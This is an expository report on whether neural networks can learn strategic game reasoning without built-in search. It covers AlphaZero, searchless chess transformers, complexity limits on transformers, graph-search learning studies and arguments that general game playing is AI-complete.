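# Can neural networks learn strategic reasoning in games without dedicated modules?

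## What strategic reasoning is and what counts as a dedicated module

Computer programs have played chess and Go better than the strongest people for years. The first programs to reach that level combined a way of judging how good a position is with a procedure that looks ahead by trying out moves and replies. Plaat's textbook on such programs, *Learning to Play* (2020), traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had both parts. So did AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero. In AlphaGo and AlphaZero, a neural network learned to judge positions. Its behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules written by people. Programmers still wrote the procedure for looking ahead.

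Programmers may not need to build look-ahead into a game-playing network. Given enough games, the network might learn to look ahead by itself, or it might learn a method that falls short of looking ahead but plays nearly as well. Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from DeepMind's AlphaGo family of programs. DeepMind described a 2017 version as starting "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate, while Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that its programmers had built the look-ahead in.

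Some of the disagreement is about what "planning" means. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network that imitates a planning program almost perfectly is itself planning. It is if planning means making choices that show foresight, but it may not be if planning means explicit look-ahead. This report uses "planning" for the mechanism of choosing an action by predicting and comparing the consequences of sequences of future actions. If the word instead described foresight in the choices, whether a network that plays well also plans would not be a separate question.

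### Other players

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as a situation in which at least one participant can do well only by anticipating how others will respond. A strategy is a set of instructions covering every situation a player could face. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given set of strategies chosen by the other players. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

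The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a river crossing to show how another player changes a decision. There are three bridges. One is safe, falling rocks kill 10% of those who use the second, and cobras kill 20% on the third. A lone traveller should take the safe bridge. The problem changes if an armed pursuer waits on the far bank and will shoot the traveller if she guesses the right bridge. She will expect the traveller to take the safe one, so the traveller should avoid it, but she can work that out too, and so on without end. The traveller should therefore choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the pursuer as well as the bridges. If the pursuer only wants the traveller dead, the equilibrium is to take the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the one with falling rocks 33% and the one with cobras 37%. The traveller then has a nearly 60% chance of surviving, whichever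 bridge the pursuer watches.

Strategic reasoning is choosing an action by working out what other players will do, given their aims, and what will result. This differs from computing an equilibrium. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2024) uses a game in which eleven players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In equilibrium, everyone picks 0. But a player who expects the others to choose at random, averaging 50, should pick about 33, and a player who expects the others to pick 33 should pick about 22. Most people stop after one or two steps of this reasoning, so picking 0 against them usually loses.

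That game requires a lot of thought about other people but hardly any planning. Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can get permanently stuck, requires plenty of planning but has no opponent. Chess involves both, which makes it a convenient test but can also make the results slightly misleading.

### One small tree

Suppose a player can make move A or move B. After A, the opponent's two possible replies leave the player at +5 or −3. After B, they leave the player at +1 or +2. A player using minimax, the classic search rule, assumes the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the player. That makes A worth −3 and B worth +1, so the player chooses B. In a finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden, working back from the final outcomes in this way finds the equilibrium.

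Chess and Go have too many branches to follow them all to the end, so programs stop partway and rely on estimates, which neural networks supply. Given a position, a policy network outputs a probability for each legal move, and a value network outputs the expected result of the game. Tree search is a procedure outside the networks that tries out moves and replies in a model of the game and compares the positions reached. AlphaZero uses a version called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which samples the more promising lines and deliberately skips others. Plaat recalls that this badly upset researchers trained in minimax, who believed the point of search was to miss nothing.

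Searchless play means choosing moves from the network's output with no tree search. The network then has to choose B directly, and its output must already account for the opponent's replies. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built chess players of this kind in three ways. One network outputs the move itself. Another scores each legal move, so in the example it would have to give A its −3 without being shown the reply that makes A bad. A third scores the positions that the legal moves lead to, so something outside the network must still apply the rules once for every move. This is a small amount of look-ahead, though Ruoss and colleagues reasonably don't call it search.

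Choosing B in the example proves very little, because a program that ignored the opponent's aims and averaged the outcomes of the replies would also choose B, by 1.5 to 1. If the +5 were +9, averaging would favour A, while minimax would still choose B. Research on chess has often skipped this kind of check. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, sorted 84 groups of recent chess studies by what they examined, and found that 63 dealt with the choice of move and 17 with longer-range planning. They do not accept high move quality alone as evidence of look-ahead, since a good move does not show how the player found it.

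Move A earns more on average than move B against a beginner who overlooks the stronger reply to either move more than four times in seven. Minimax doesn't account for how often an opponent makes mistakes. To take advantage of them, a player needs some model of this particular opponent.

Self-play means training a program by having it play against copies of itself, which is how AlphaZero learned. The Elo rating is a scale of playing strength on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. Ratings from different pools of players aren't directly comparable. For example, the largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained had a rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess and 2299 against other programs there.

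### One game or any game

A program that is superhuman at one game can be useless at another. Marcus notes that a person who knows Go can play on a board of a different size or shape without retraining from scratch, but AlphaZero could not. NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* reports that an even smaller change, shifting the colours or positions on the screen, can make a trained video-game program ineffective.

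Researchers call the broader ability general game playing. *Regular Games* (2025) describes it as artificial general intelligence narrowed to games, on the belief that an intelligent agent should adapt to any game it meets, not just one its makers had in mind. In a program like AlphaZero, the hand-written tree search meets this standard better than the learned network, because the search works on any game it can simulate, while the network can play only the game it was trained on. But the search needs a fast, accurate simulation. Board games have exact rules that a computer can run millions of times, while most modern video games offer nothing as fast or accurate, as NYU Tandon School of Engineering points out.

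### Where a module can sit

A dedicated module is a component that people designed for planning or for reasoning about players, such as a tree search, an equilibrium solver or a supplied game simulator. Every network has some design in it, so general-purpose parts are excluded. Marcus counts AlphaZero's convolutional layers, which detect the same pattern anywhere on the board, as built-in structure alongside the tree search. These layers are built in, but they are not a dedicated module here because the same kind of layer is also used to recognise photographs.

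A dedicated module can be built into the network's design. Guez and colleagues list networks whose structure mirrors a search tree, a forward simulation, or a standard method for finding routes through a grid. Training determines the details, but the designers choose the overall form of the computation in advance.

The more familiar kind of module runs while the system chooses its moves. AlphaZero's tree search is one example. Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, has more parts. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) credits Cicero's human-level play to a language model working with a game-theoretic planner and a model of the opponents.

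A module used only in training is easy to overlook because it is absent during play. Ruoss and colleagues used the search-based chess engine Stockfish to score about 15 billion position-move pairs, then trained networks to predict the scores. This is amortised planning, which means training a network to give immediately the answer that a search would have computed. The finished player runs no search, but everything it learned about good moves came from one. The same is largely true of AlphaZero with its search switched off, because that search produced the games and move choices its network learned from. These players show what a network can store, but not whether it could have learned it without a search to teach it.

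Finally, a model can write its own tools. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a game's rules and the records of a few random games, then writes a simulator of the game in Python. Automatic tests compare the simulator's predictions with the records, and the model revises its code until every test passes or it runs out of attempts. A standard MCTS then uses the simulator to play the game. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) applied this method to Connect Four, where MCTS with the simulator beat the same language model choosing moves directly by 29 to 1. People supplied the search procedure in both cases, but in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), language models write the search as well.

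### Three positions

One view is that a general network can learn strategic reasoning with enough training. Guez and colleagues gave an early statement of this view. They trained a network with no planning structure on Sokoban, and after a billion steps it solved 99% of test levels. A network designed to run imagined simulations solved 84%, and one shaped like a search tree solved 57%. The general network also solved considerably more levels when it had extra time before its first move, as one would expect of a planner. Planning structure did help at first in a simpler maze task, where a network built for route-finding solved 80% of mazes after a million steps and the general network solved 30%. By ten million steps the general network was slightly ahead, 99% to 97%. On this evidence, planning structure sped up learning but did not improve final performance. But neither task has an opponent,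 so the results don't show whether a general network can learn to reason about other players' aims.

Others hold that built-in structure is needed. Marcus argues that AlphaZero succeeded because its makers built in the right things, above all tree search. He is right that they built it in, but it is harder to show that a network could not have succeeded without it. Here he relies on a guess that DeepMind had tried a less structured system on Go, failed, and not reported it. Later work supports the view more firmly. The searchless networks of Ruoss and colleagues never fully matched the engine used to train them. Research announced in Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026) also found pattern learning insufficient for games, and suggested that abstract representations or hybrid designs may help.

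The remaining view is that general strategic skill arrives only with general intelligence, so mastering one game, with or without a module, is irrelevant. Julian Togelius and colleagues come close to this view in the paper that NYU Tandon School of Engineering summarises. Their standard is a system that learns an unfamiliar game from scratch in roughly the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, and they expect that to require new architectures and new ways of learning. Their verdict on present systems may soon be out of date, but their underlying claim, that playing any game well draws on most of what people mean by intelligence, could hold for longer. Plain tree search already plays a great many games tolerably if someone supplies the rules in a form it can run, which is a difficulty for this view.

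The positions lead to different expectations about four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | A general network suffices | Built-in structure is needed | Only with general intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search removed at play | Play weakens, but the gap closes as networks and training grow | A gap remains at any size, worst where exact calculation matters | Says little, since skill at one game is narrow either way |
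| Network opened up | Future moves appear inside, and altering them alters the choice | Patterns and rules of thumb, or look-ahead too short to replace a search | Any look-ahead works only for the game in training |
| New game | Skill carries over once training is varied enough | The network alone does badly; a search with the right simulator rescues it | Skill rises only along with ability at unrelated tasks |
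| Comparison with people | Networks match people, including at reading opponents, with nothing added | Networks match people only with modules attached | People learn unfamiliar games faster until systems rival them broadly |

The second row already has an example. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the internals of a Sokoban network and found future moves stored there. This finding fits the first column and does not conflict with the last.

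Language models that write their own simulators are harder to classify. The system that Lehrach and colleagues built relies on search to play, as proponents of built-in structure would expect. But a neural network produced the part specific to each game, and a model that can turn the rules of an unfamiliar game into working code arguably already has a fair amount of general intelligence. A more informative experiment would give the model a new game without instructions about method to see whether it builds a search unprompted, then test how well it plays when it isn't allowed to build one.

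## What complexity theory says about playing without search

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Its classic results about games apply to every possible player, so they can't settle whether a network needs a tree search. More recent results are more useful here because they concern transformers, the kind of network used in language models and in the chess players that Ruoss and colleagues built.

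### Games on growing boards

To measure how hard chess is, theorists generalize it to an n×n board with more pieces. They then study how the number of steps needed to decide whether the player to move can force a win from a given position grows with n. Problems in the class P can be solved in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. Problems in PSPACE can be solved with an amount of memory that stays within such a limit, however many steps they take. Problems in EXPTIME can be solved in a number of steps that grows at most exponentially, such as doubling each time n increases by one.

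Theorists compare problems using reductions, which are quick procedures that turn any case of problem A into a case of problem B with the same answer. A fast method for B then also gives a fast method for A. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it, which makes it as hard as anything in the class. Joseph Culberson showed in 1997 that a designer can arrange Sokoban's walls and boxes so that pushing the boxes imitates a computer with limited memory, and the level has a solution exactly when that computer would answer yes. Sokoban is therefore PSPACE-complete, and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for the game's difficulty.

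Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess generalized to n × n boards is EXPTIME-complete, and J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983. The chess result depends on leaving out the fifty-move rule, because the proof needs games that can last an exponential number of moves.

Finding an equilibrium belongs to a different complexity class, called PPAD. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, so the difficulty lies in finding one. PPAD covers problems where a solution must exist for the same reason that a path with one end must have another. The path may be exponentially long, and theorists doubt there is a general shortcut to the other end. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed in 2006 that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with several players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended this to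 two-player games. The exception is two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, which a standard method solves quickly given the full table of payoffs.

The result for chess and Go is more secure than the one for Sokoban. Theorists have proved that EXPTIME is larger than P, so no program can play perfect chess or Go on every size of board in polynomial time. The same conclusion for Sokoban requires PSPACE to be larger than P. That would follow from P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. P ≠ NP was still unproved on 25 November 2026, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reacted to a run of AI results in the field by predicting that a proof was not far off (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026).

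All of this applies to anything that computes, including a person with pen and paper. Adding search to a network doesn't get around the theorem. AlphaZero's search, for example, examines a limited number of lines per move, so it would also miss forced wins on a large enough board.

The theorems also don't limit play on an ordinary board. Chess has a finite number of legal positions, something like 10^44, so a table of the best move in each one exists mathematically, and looking up a move takes a fixed amount of time. By this standard 8×8 chess is trivially easy, although nobody could ever build the table. Even on growing boards, completeness only means that some positions are hard, and the ones in the proofs are artificial and would never come up in a real game. The chess theorem also assumes one program for all boards. Someone who trained a new network for each size could spend exponential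 time on training and store the results in the weights, which is an extreme form of amortised planning.

### How many steps a transformer can take

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words in a language model and mostly board squares in the chess networks. It passes the tokens through a stack of layers. Within a layer, every token collects information from the others at the same time. Each layer has to wait for the previous one to finish, so the number of layers limits how many steps the network can carry out in sequence.

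William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a class of circuits called TC0 can compute anything a transformer computes in one pass. As the input gets longer, the number of levels in these circuits stays fixed and the number of gates grows only polynomially. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

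The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and arithmetic precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey, explains why precision matters. Transformers with a fixed number of bits of precision fall into a weaker class that can't even compute a majority. Unlimited precision can make them considerably more powerful, but most researchers consider it unrealistic.

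TC0 lies inside P, so a transformer that answers in one pass can't play perfect chess on boards of every size. It's less clear what else it can't do, because as of August 2026 nobody had proved that TC0 is smaller than P. Most theorists believe that it is, and that some problems in P need a long chain of steps that no amount of parallel work can replace. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, illustrate this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many squares independently, while in a hard one each square depends on others. They also constructed single-player decision problems in which, if that belief is right, even roughly optimal play needs many steps in sequence. But they concede that a parallel method may handle most cases in practice, or get close enough to the right answer to be useful. This matters a lot for chess, where being nearly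 right is usually good enough.

A language model can take more steps by writing, because each token it writes becomes part of its input and its layers run again with the earlier results to build on. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the gain depends on how much the model writes. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little or nothing. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can imitate any machine with a fixed number of internal states, so it can track the current state through a long list of changes. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with polynomially many steps, transformers with a slightly idealised form of attention can solve exactly the problems in P, which do not include perfect chess on growing boards.

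Chain of thought isn't a dedicated module, because it is a general way of using a language model that works the same for arithmetic or law. Recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, also avoid the limit without a dedicated module. Guez and colleagues' Sokoban network, which improved when given extra time, was recurrent. So the theory is a reason to doubt that a single pass is enough for strategic play, but not a reason to prefer a hand-written tree search over other ways of adding steps.

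### Four plies in sixteen layers

The TC0 result is also about growing inputs, so it proves nothing about an 8×8 board. For that, it helps to do some counting.

A ply is one move by one side. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so looking four plies ahead gives about 30^4 = 810,000 lines of play. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network has 16 layers, and Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero, used a network with 15 comparable blocks. If each layer could evaluate only one line, the 16-layer network would evaluate 16 of the 810,000.

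In practice each layer does many computations at once. The larger chess network represents the board and the move it is scoring as 79 tokens with 1,024 numbers each, or about 81,000 numbers per layer. To judge that move by following every line for four more plies, it would have to store ten lines in each number while also keeping track of the board. This isn't impossible, since a number can hold more than one piece of information, but it's hard to believe a network works this way.

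It could instead ignore most of the lines. In the earlier example with moves A and B, a program that already knows B is worth +1 can skip A's other reply once it finds the one worth −3. If the program always tries the best moves first, this trick cuts 810,000 lines to 1,799. But it has to know which moves are best before searching them, and it can skip a line only after seeing the result of an earlier one. This makes the trick awkward for a network that does nearly everything in parallel.

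The other option is compression. Different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position, so they don't need separate analysis. A network can also sometimes predict the outcome from a familiar pattern, such as a king trapped behind its own pawns, without following the moves. Both shortcuts depend on the position, so a network that relies on them will do badly where the order of moves matters and the pattern is misleading.

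A transformer's layers can look much further ahead when the input already contains every position. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies transformers that look for a route through a graph, a set of points joined by one-way links, with all the links listed in the input. Two layers can carry out depth-first search, which follows one route until it fails and then backs up to try another. A single layer would have to be far wider to do this on graphs with many links. With k layers, where k is at least three, a transformer can look 1 + 2^(k−3) links ahead, which is 8,193 links for 16 layers.

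Reach grows this fast because layers can combine earlier results. If a network has worked out what lies within four links of every point, the next layer can join those results to cover eight links. This shortcut is harder to use in chess, because the input is a single position and the network must generate the positions that follow. Writing out everything within four plies could take as many as 837,931 positions.

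### What training finds

All of these theorems are about what a network could compute with the right weights, which training may never find. Graphs are a good way to study whether training finds them, because researchers can generate unlimited examples and control how far ahead the network must look in each.

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, gave small transformers a graph, a starting point and a goal, and trained them to output the next point on a route. A six-layer network trained on randomly generated graphs, which rarely require looking more than a link or two ahead, did badly on longer searches, including lengths it had seen in training. When trained instead on examples spread evenly over all lengths, the same network was almost perfect. The researchers found that it had learned to combine results in the way just described, with each layer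 joining sets of reachable points for every point in the graph at once.

Graph size was a bigger problem. As the graphs grew, fewer training runs succeeded, and larger networks showed no clear advantage. When the network was allowed to write out a depth-first search, three layers were enough for every graph size tested, but larger graphs were still harder to learn. These networks were tiny by the standards of language models, and Saparov and colleagues allow that much larger ones might behave differently.

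A network can also fail because of the way training presents the answers. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, used a graph in which several separate paths lead out from a centre, and asked for the path that ends at a given goal. Only the first step requires a choice, because the paths don't branch after that. Language models usually learn to predict each token while seeing the correct tokens before it. Here, that let the networks get every later step right by looking up a single link, so they learned nothing from those steps about choosing a path. They guessed the first step, and with five paths they were right about a fifth of the time, even though they had fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly.

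Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the first step is so hard to learn alone because partial progress doesn't improve the network's predictions. If finding the path takes five operations and the network has ten candidates for each, only one of the 100,000 combinations gives the right answer, and the rest do no better than chance. When they trained networks to write the path backwards from the goal, even small ones learned the task. Writing the path backwards requires the same information as finding the first step, so the networks had not failed for lack of layers.

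Later work has narrowed the claim. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, reproduced the failure on graphs with only nine points, then made the task learnable by hiding or replacing some of the correct earlier tokens during training. Frydenlund thinks this worked because it forced the network to practise finding parts of a path. Larger graphs remained harder. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes the failure to the training objective. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) found that predicting several tokens at once worked better on these graphs and on logic and arithmetic puzzles. The shape of the graph also matters. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), networks learned almost perfectly which points of a grid were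 connected, but struggled when the graph consisted of separate chains.

Ma and Sojoudi proved that an idealised version of the usual training method teaches a two-layer transformer to write out a depth-first search, and that the trained transformer also works on graphs it hasn't seen. The proof requires carefully chosen training examples, which fits what Saparov and colleagues found.

The chess networks avoid the problem that Bachmann and Nagarajan identified because they receive only the current board, not the moves that follow. Their training examples may be a bigger weakness. Ruoss and colleagues took the positions from ordinary games on Lichess. If most of those positions require only general judgement or a short tactic, the training data resemble the random graphs, with few examples that require a long calculation.

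The limit on steps and the shortage of hard examples together suggest that a searchless network should play well on average, as the chess networks do. It should fail mainly in rare positions where the result depends on a long, exact sequence of moves that no familiar pattern reveals. Extra layers should make these failures rarer but not eliminate them, and search or a chain of thought should help most in these positions. If a network's mistakes were just as common in positions that need no calculation, a shortage of serial steps could not be the main explanation.

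## The argument that general strategic play is as hard as general intelligence

The completeness results for Sokoban and for chess on growing boards are theorems. AI researchers use the term "AI-complete" much more loosely, for a problem so hard that solving it would take a machine as intelligent as a person. The 1991 Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gave vision and natural language as examples, because every attempt to solve them had been hindered by the amount of background knowledge they seemed to need. If the problem of playing any game well is AI-complete, a network that learns to solve it must also gain the means to do nearly everything else people can do.

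In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), Yampolskiy tried to define the slang term "AI-complete" mathematically. He starts with the class of problems that can be solved by a "human oracle", an imaginary function with the combined abilities of all human minds. A problem is AI-complete if it belongs to this class and a fast procedure can convert every other problem in the class into it. His first example is the Turing test, in which a machine must answer a judge's questions as a person would. His proof is that the judge may ask anything, so any problem that a person can solve can be given to the machine as a question.

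This establishes less than the chess theorem, which rules out any fast solution as the board grows. Nobody has a comparable result about the human oracle, because nobody can write down exactly what people can do. Yampolskiy's definition can be used to show that some problems are equally hard, but not that any of them is hard. His list of conjectured cases includes machine translation, which computers now do well. Either translation doesn't require general intelligence or language models have a good deal of it, and the label doesn't help us decide which.

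Ordinary chess fails Yampolskiy's test because a position holds too little information to encode an arbitrary question. Chess has about 10^44 legal positions, so one position carries roughly 146 bits, or 18 characters of text at 8 bits each. The case that general game playing is as hard as general intelligence is stronger, and people have based it on the variety of games, the cleverness of opponents and the use of language.

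### Every task as a game

If people can turn any task into a game, a program that plays every game well can do every task well, which is what most people mean by general intelligence.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, put this idea in a formal framework. An agent chooses actions, and after each one the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one example, someone tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, keeping the coins if it is right. The agent should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased it should notice the bias and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, problem or test fits this framework.

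They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it by adding up an agent's results in all of them:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, and E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Collecting the full reward in an environment with a 10-bit description adds about 0.001 to the score, but with a 30-bit description it adds only about a billionth. Deep Blue scores very low because it plays only chess, which takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter rank it below an agent that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

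A theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score. It considers every environment in E that fits what it has seen, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general.

Turning a task into a game requires a rule that converts outcomes into rewards, and for many tasks writing that rule is the hard part. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the universe does not itself assign rewards to particular agents. They say a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system to interpret what happens, but they make it part of the environment for simplicity.

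Chess on growing boards shows how much of the work in this step can be done outside the player. Because deciding who wins on such boards is EXPTIME-complete, a perfect player could in principle help translate a novel. Someone would first write a program that scores any proposed translation. A known procedure would then turn questions such as "does any translation beginning with the letter A score above 90?" into enormous chess positions, and the player would answer each question by determining who wins. All the understanding of language would be in the scoring program, which the chess player did not help write.

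A defender of the argument can reply that E also includes environments in which the reward comes from a simulated reader who likes good translations, and that an agent has to learn for itself what the reader likes in order to do well there. This reply counts translation as a game, which reduces the argument to the claim that a machine able to do every task can do every task. That claim is true but explains little about games.

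### Which games count

The formula is also a problematic measure because the length of the shortest program depends on which universal computer, called the reference machine, runs it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect of this choice can be arbitrarily large. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. For any habit that a program can follow, such as always pressing the left button, Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that puts nearly all the weight on a world that gives no further reward once the agent breaks the habit. Under that machine, an agent with the habit scores close to the maximum, while the original AIXI can score close to the minimum.

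Such machines are contrived, but nobody has found a principled way to exclude them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that allowing only machines that a natural machine can imitate with a short program still requires someone to choose the natural machine.

The preference for simple environments is controversial too. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects favoring simple ones. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a K above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those at 100 or below. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) defends the preference, arguing that complex games are so much more numerous that together they still carry substantial weight. Both points can be right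 because the weights have to add up to a finite total, so complex games can matter a great deal up to some length and hardly at all beyond it.

Schaul and colleagues wanted a test that someone could run, so they restricted E to games. They define a game as a formal system of rules whose outcomes have different values and depend partly on what the player does. In place of K they use the length of the game's description plus the logarithm of the time it takes to run, both of which a computer can measure or estimate. The test draws games at random, with short and fast ones more likely. A program practises each game until it signals that it is ready or runs out of time, and only its average score after that signal counts. If the game comes with a fixed opponent, the length of the description includes the opponent's program.

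Drawing games at random requires a language for describing them. Researchers at Stanford had designed one for the General Game Playing Competition, which began in 2005 with a $10,000 prize. Each program receives the rules of a game as statements in formal logic that specify the legal moves, how each move changes the position, when the game ends and what each player scores. It has a fixed time to study the rules, then must play without human help. The organisers wanted to stop programmers from doing the interesting analysis in advance, as Deep Blue's programmers had done.

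The competition was much narrower than its name suggests, since its language covered only finite games in which nothing is hidden. Schaul and colleagues add that giving programs the full rules arguably tests parsing and internal simulation more than learning from experience. A program can do well at such games with logic and search, and hardly anyone would call it generally intelligent.

Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015), in *General Video Game Playing as a Benchmark for Human-Competitive AI*, proposed a considerably harder test. The program plays a varied set of unannounced video games with only the picture, sound and controls that a person would have. It must work out the goal of each game and which signals mean progress. It reaches human level if its average ranking across the games beats half of the human players. Text adventures would test its language, trivia games would test its knowledge,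 and even computerised intelligence tests could count as games. Since the set could include intelligence tests, it isn't surprising that playing everything in it would require intelligence.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) present the current form of the argument in *AI GAMESTORE*. They propose testing machines on "all conceivable human games", meaning games that people design for people. This excludes most computable games, which nobody would build or enjoy. They argue that people invent and pass on games to prepare for life, so human games together exercise the abilities that life demands.

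That is a claim about human culture, and it's plausible for quick decisions, puzzles and contests. It is less convincing for work that takes ten years to show results or that nobody knows how to score. The first hundred games chosen by Ying and colleagues illustrate the problem, because they include only games that a person can reasonably play within a few minutes, that produce a numerical score and that don't need much specialist knowledge. The last condition excluded poker. Ying and colleagues accept that these games cover only a small part of the full range.

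So the universality argument is true almost by definition for the set of all computable games, and it fails for board games when the rules are supplied. It is reasonable to expect the argument to hold for human games, but nobody has proved it.

### Opponents as clever as oneself

Even a single game might demand general intelligence if the opponent has it. Schaul and colleagues say that a program will usually need to model and predict the other players in a game. Under this argument, predicting an equally clever player takes all of the program's own intelligence, because the program must be able to follow any line of thought that the player might follow.

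This requirement is too strong, because a chess player has to anticipate only the opponent's moves, and most of what the opponent knows doesn't affect them. Exact prediction between equals can also be impossible. If two programs each predict the other by running a complete copy of it, each copy has to run a further copy, and neither program ever moves. Similarly, AIXI considers only environments that a computer could simulate, but no computer can simulate AIXI, so it doesn't consider a game against a second AIXI. Players who do predict their equals must be using a less complete method, like the people in the two-thirds game who stop reasoning after a step or two.

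In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player doesn't need to predict the opponent, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against anyone. The traveller at the three bridges who follows the equilibrium has the same chance of surviving whether the pursuer reasons brilliantly or chooses at random. The traveller needs to know which actions are open to the pursuer, but not how she will choose among them. Poker programs have beaten professionals largely by approximating an equilibrium.

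The guarantee makes equilibrium play a good way to avoid losing, but it is a rather poor way to win as much as possible against weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time. On average this breaks even against everyone, including a child who always picks rock, while a player who noticed the habit would win every round by picking paper.

With more players, or with interests that partly agree, there is no such guarantee. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right. A driver who keeps left because that is part of an equilibrium will still hit one who keeps right for the same reason. Each driver needs some idea of what the other will do, as does each player in the two-thirds game.

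General strategic play therefore needs some way of predicting other players, though chess, Go and two-player poker are poor tests of this ability. Nobody has shown that such play requires full general intelligence. A rough model of what the other players want and how far ahead they think may be enough for most games.

### Games that people win by talking

Negotiation seems to demand more. In Diplomacy, seven players make private deals before they all move at once, and they can talk about anything. If a good player must understand whatever the others may say, and understanding language takes general intelligence, then Diplomacy is AI-complete. Yampolskiy argues that answering questions at a human level is AI-complete if the questions can refer to earlier ones. He also lists foreign policy, perhaps the real task closest to Diplomacy, among the problems conjectured to be AI-complete.

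Diplomacy players can say anything, but most of the useful talk is about who will move where and who will support whom. A player can ignore or deflect the rest. Cicero reached human level at the game, though it could do little else.

An opponent who knew about such a gap could exploit it. The judge in a Turing test looks for a subject the machine can't handle, and a negotiator could do the same by tying a deal to a favour outside the game or to something the two sides discussed last year. How much understanding a negotiation game requires therefore depends on how hard the other players probe and what the rules let them offer. Playing against friendly strangers who discuss only the game may not require much.

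The claim that understanding language takes general intelligence is harder to judge now that computers converse fluently. Under Yampolskiy's definition, a machine that had fully solved language could also play Connect Four, because a fast procedure could turn any position into a question for it to answer. Yet the language model that wrote a working Connect Four simulator lost almost every game to a tree search that used the simulator. In practice, then, a model can use language fluently without playing strategic games well. Either this model had not solved language in Yampolskiy's sense, or that sense is far from the ordinary one.

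### What happened with chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written an early chess program, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* records that Simon had predicted a year earlier that a computer would be world champion within ten years. A computer first beat the world champion forty years after that prediction, and it could not play draughts.

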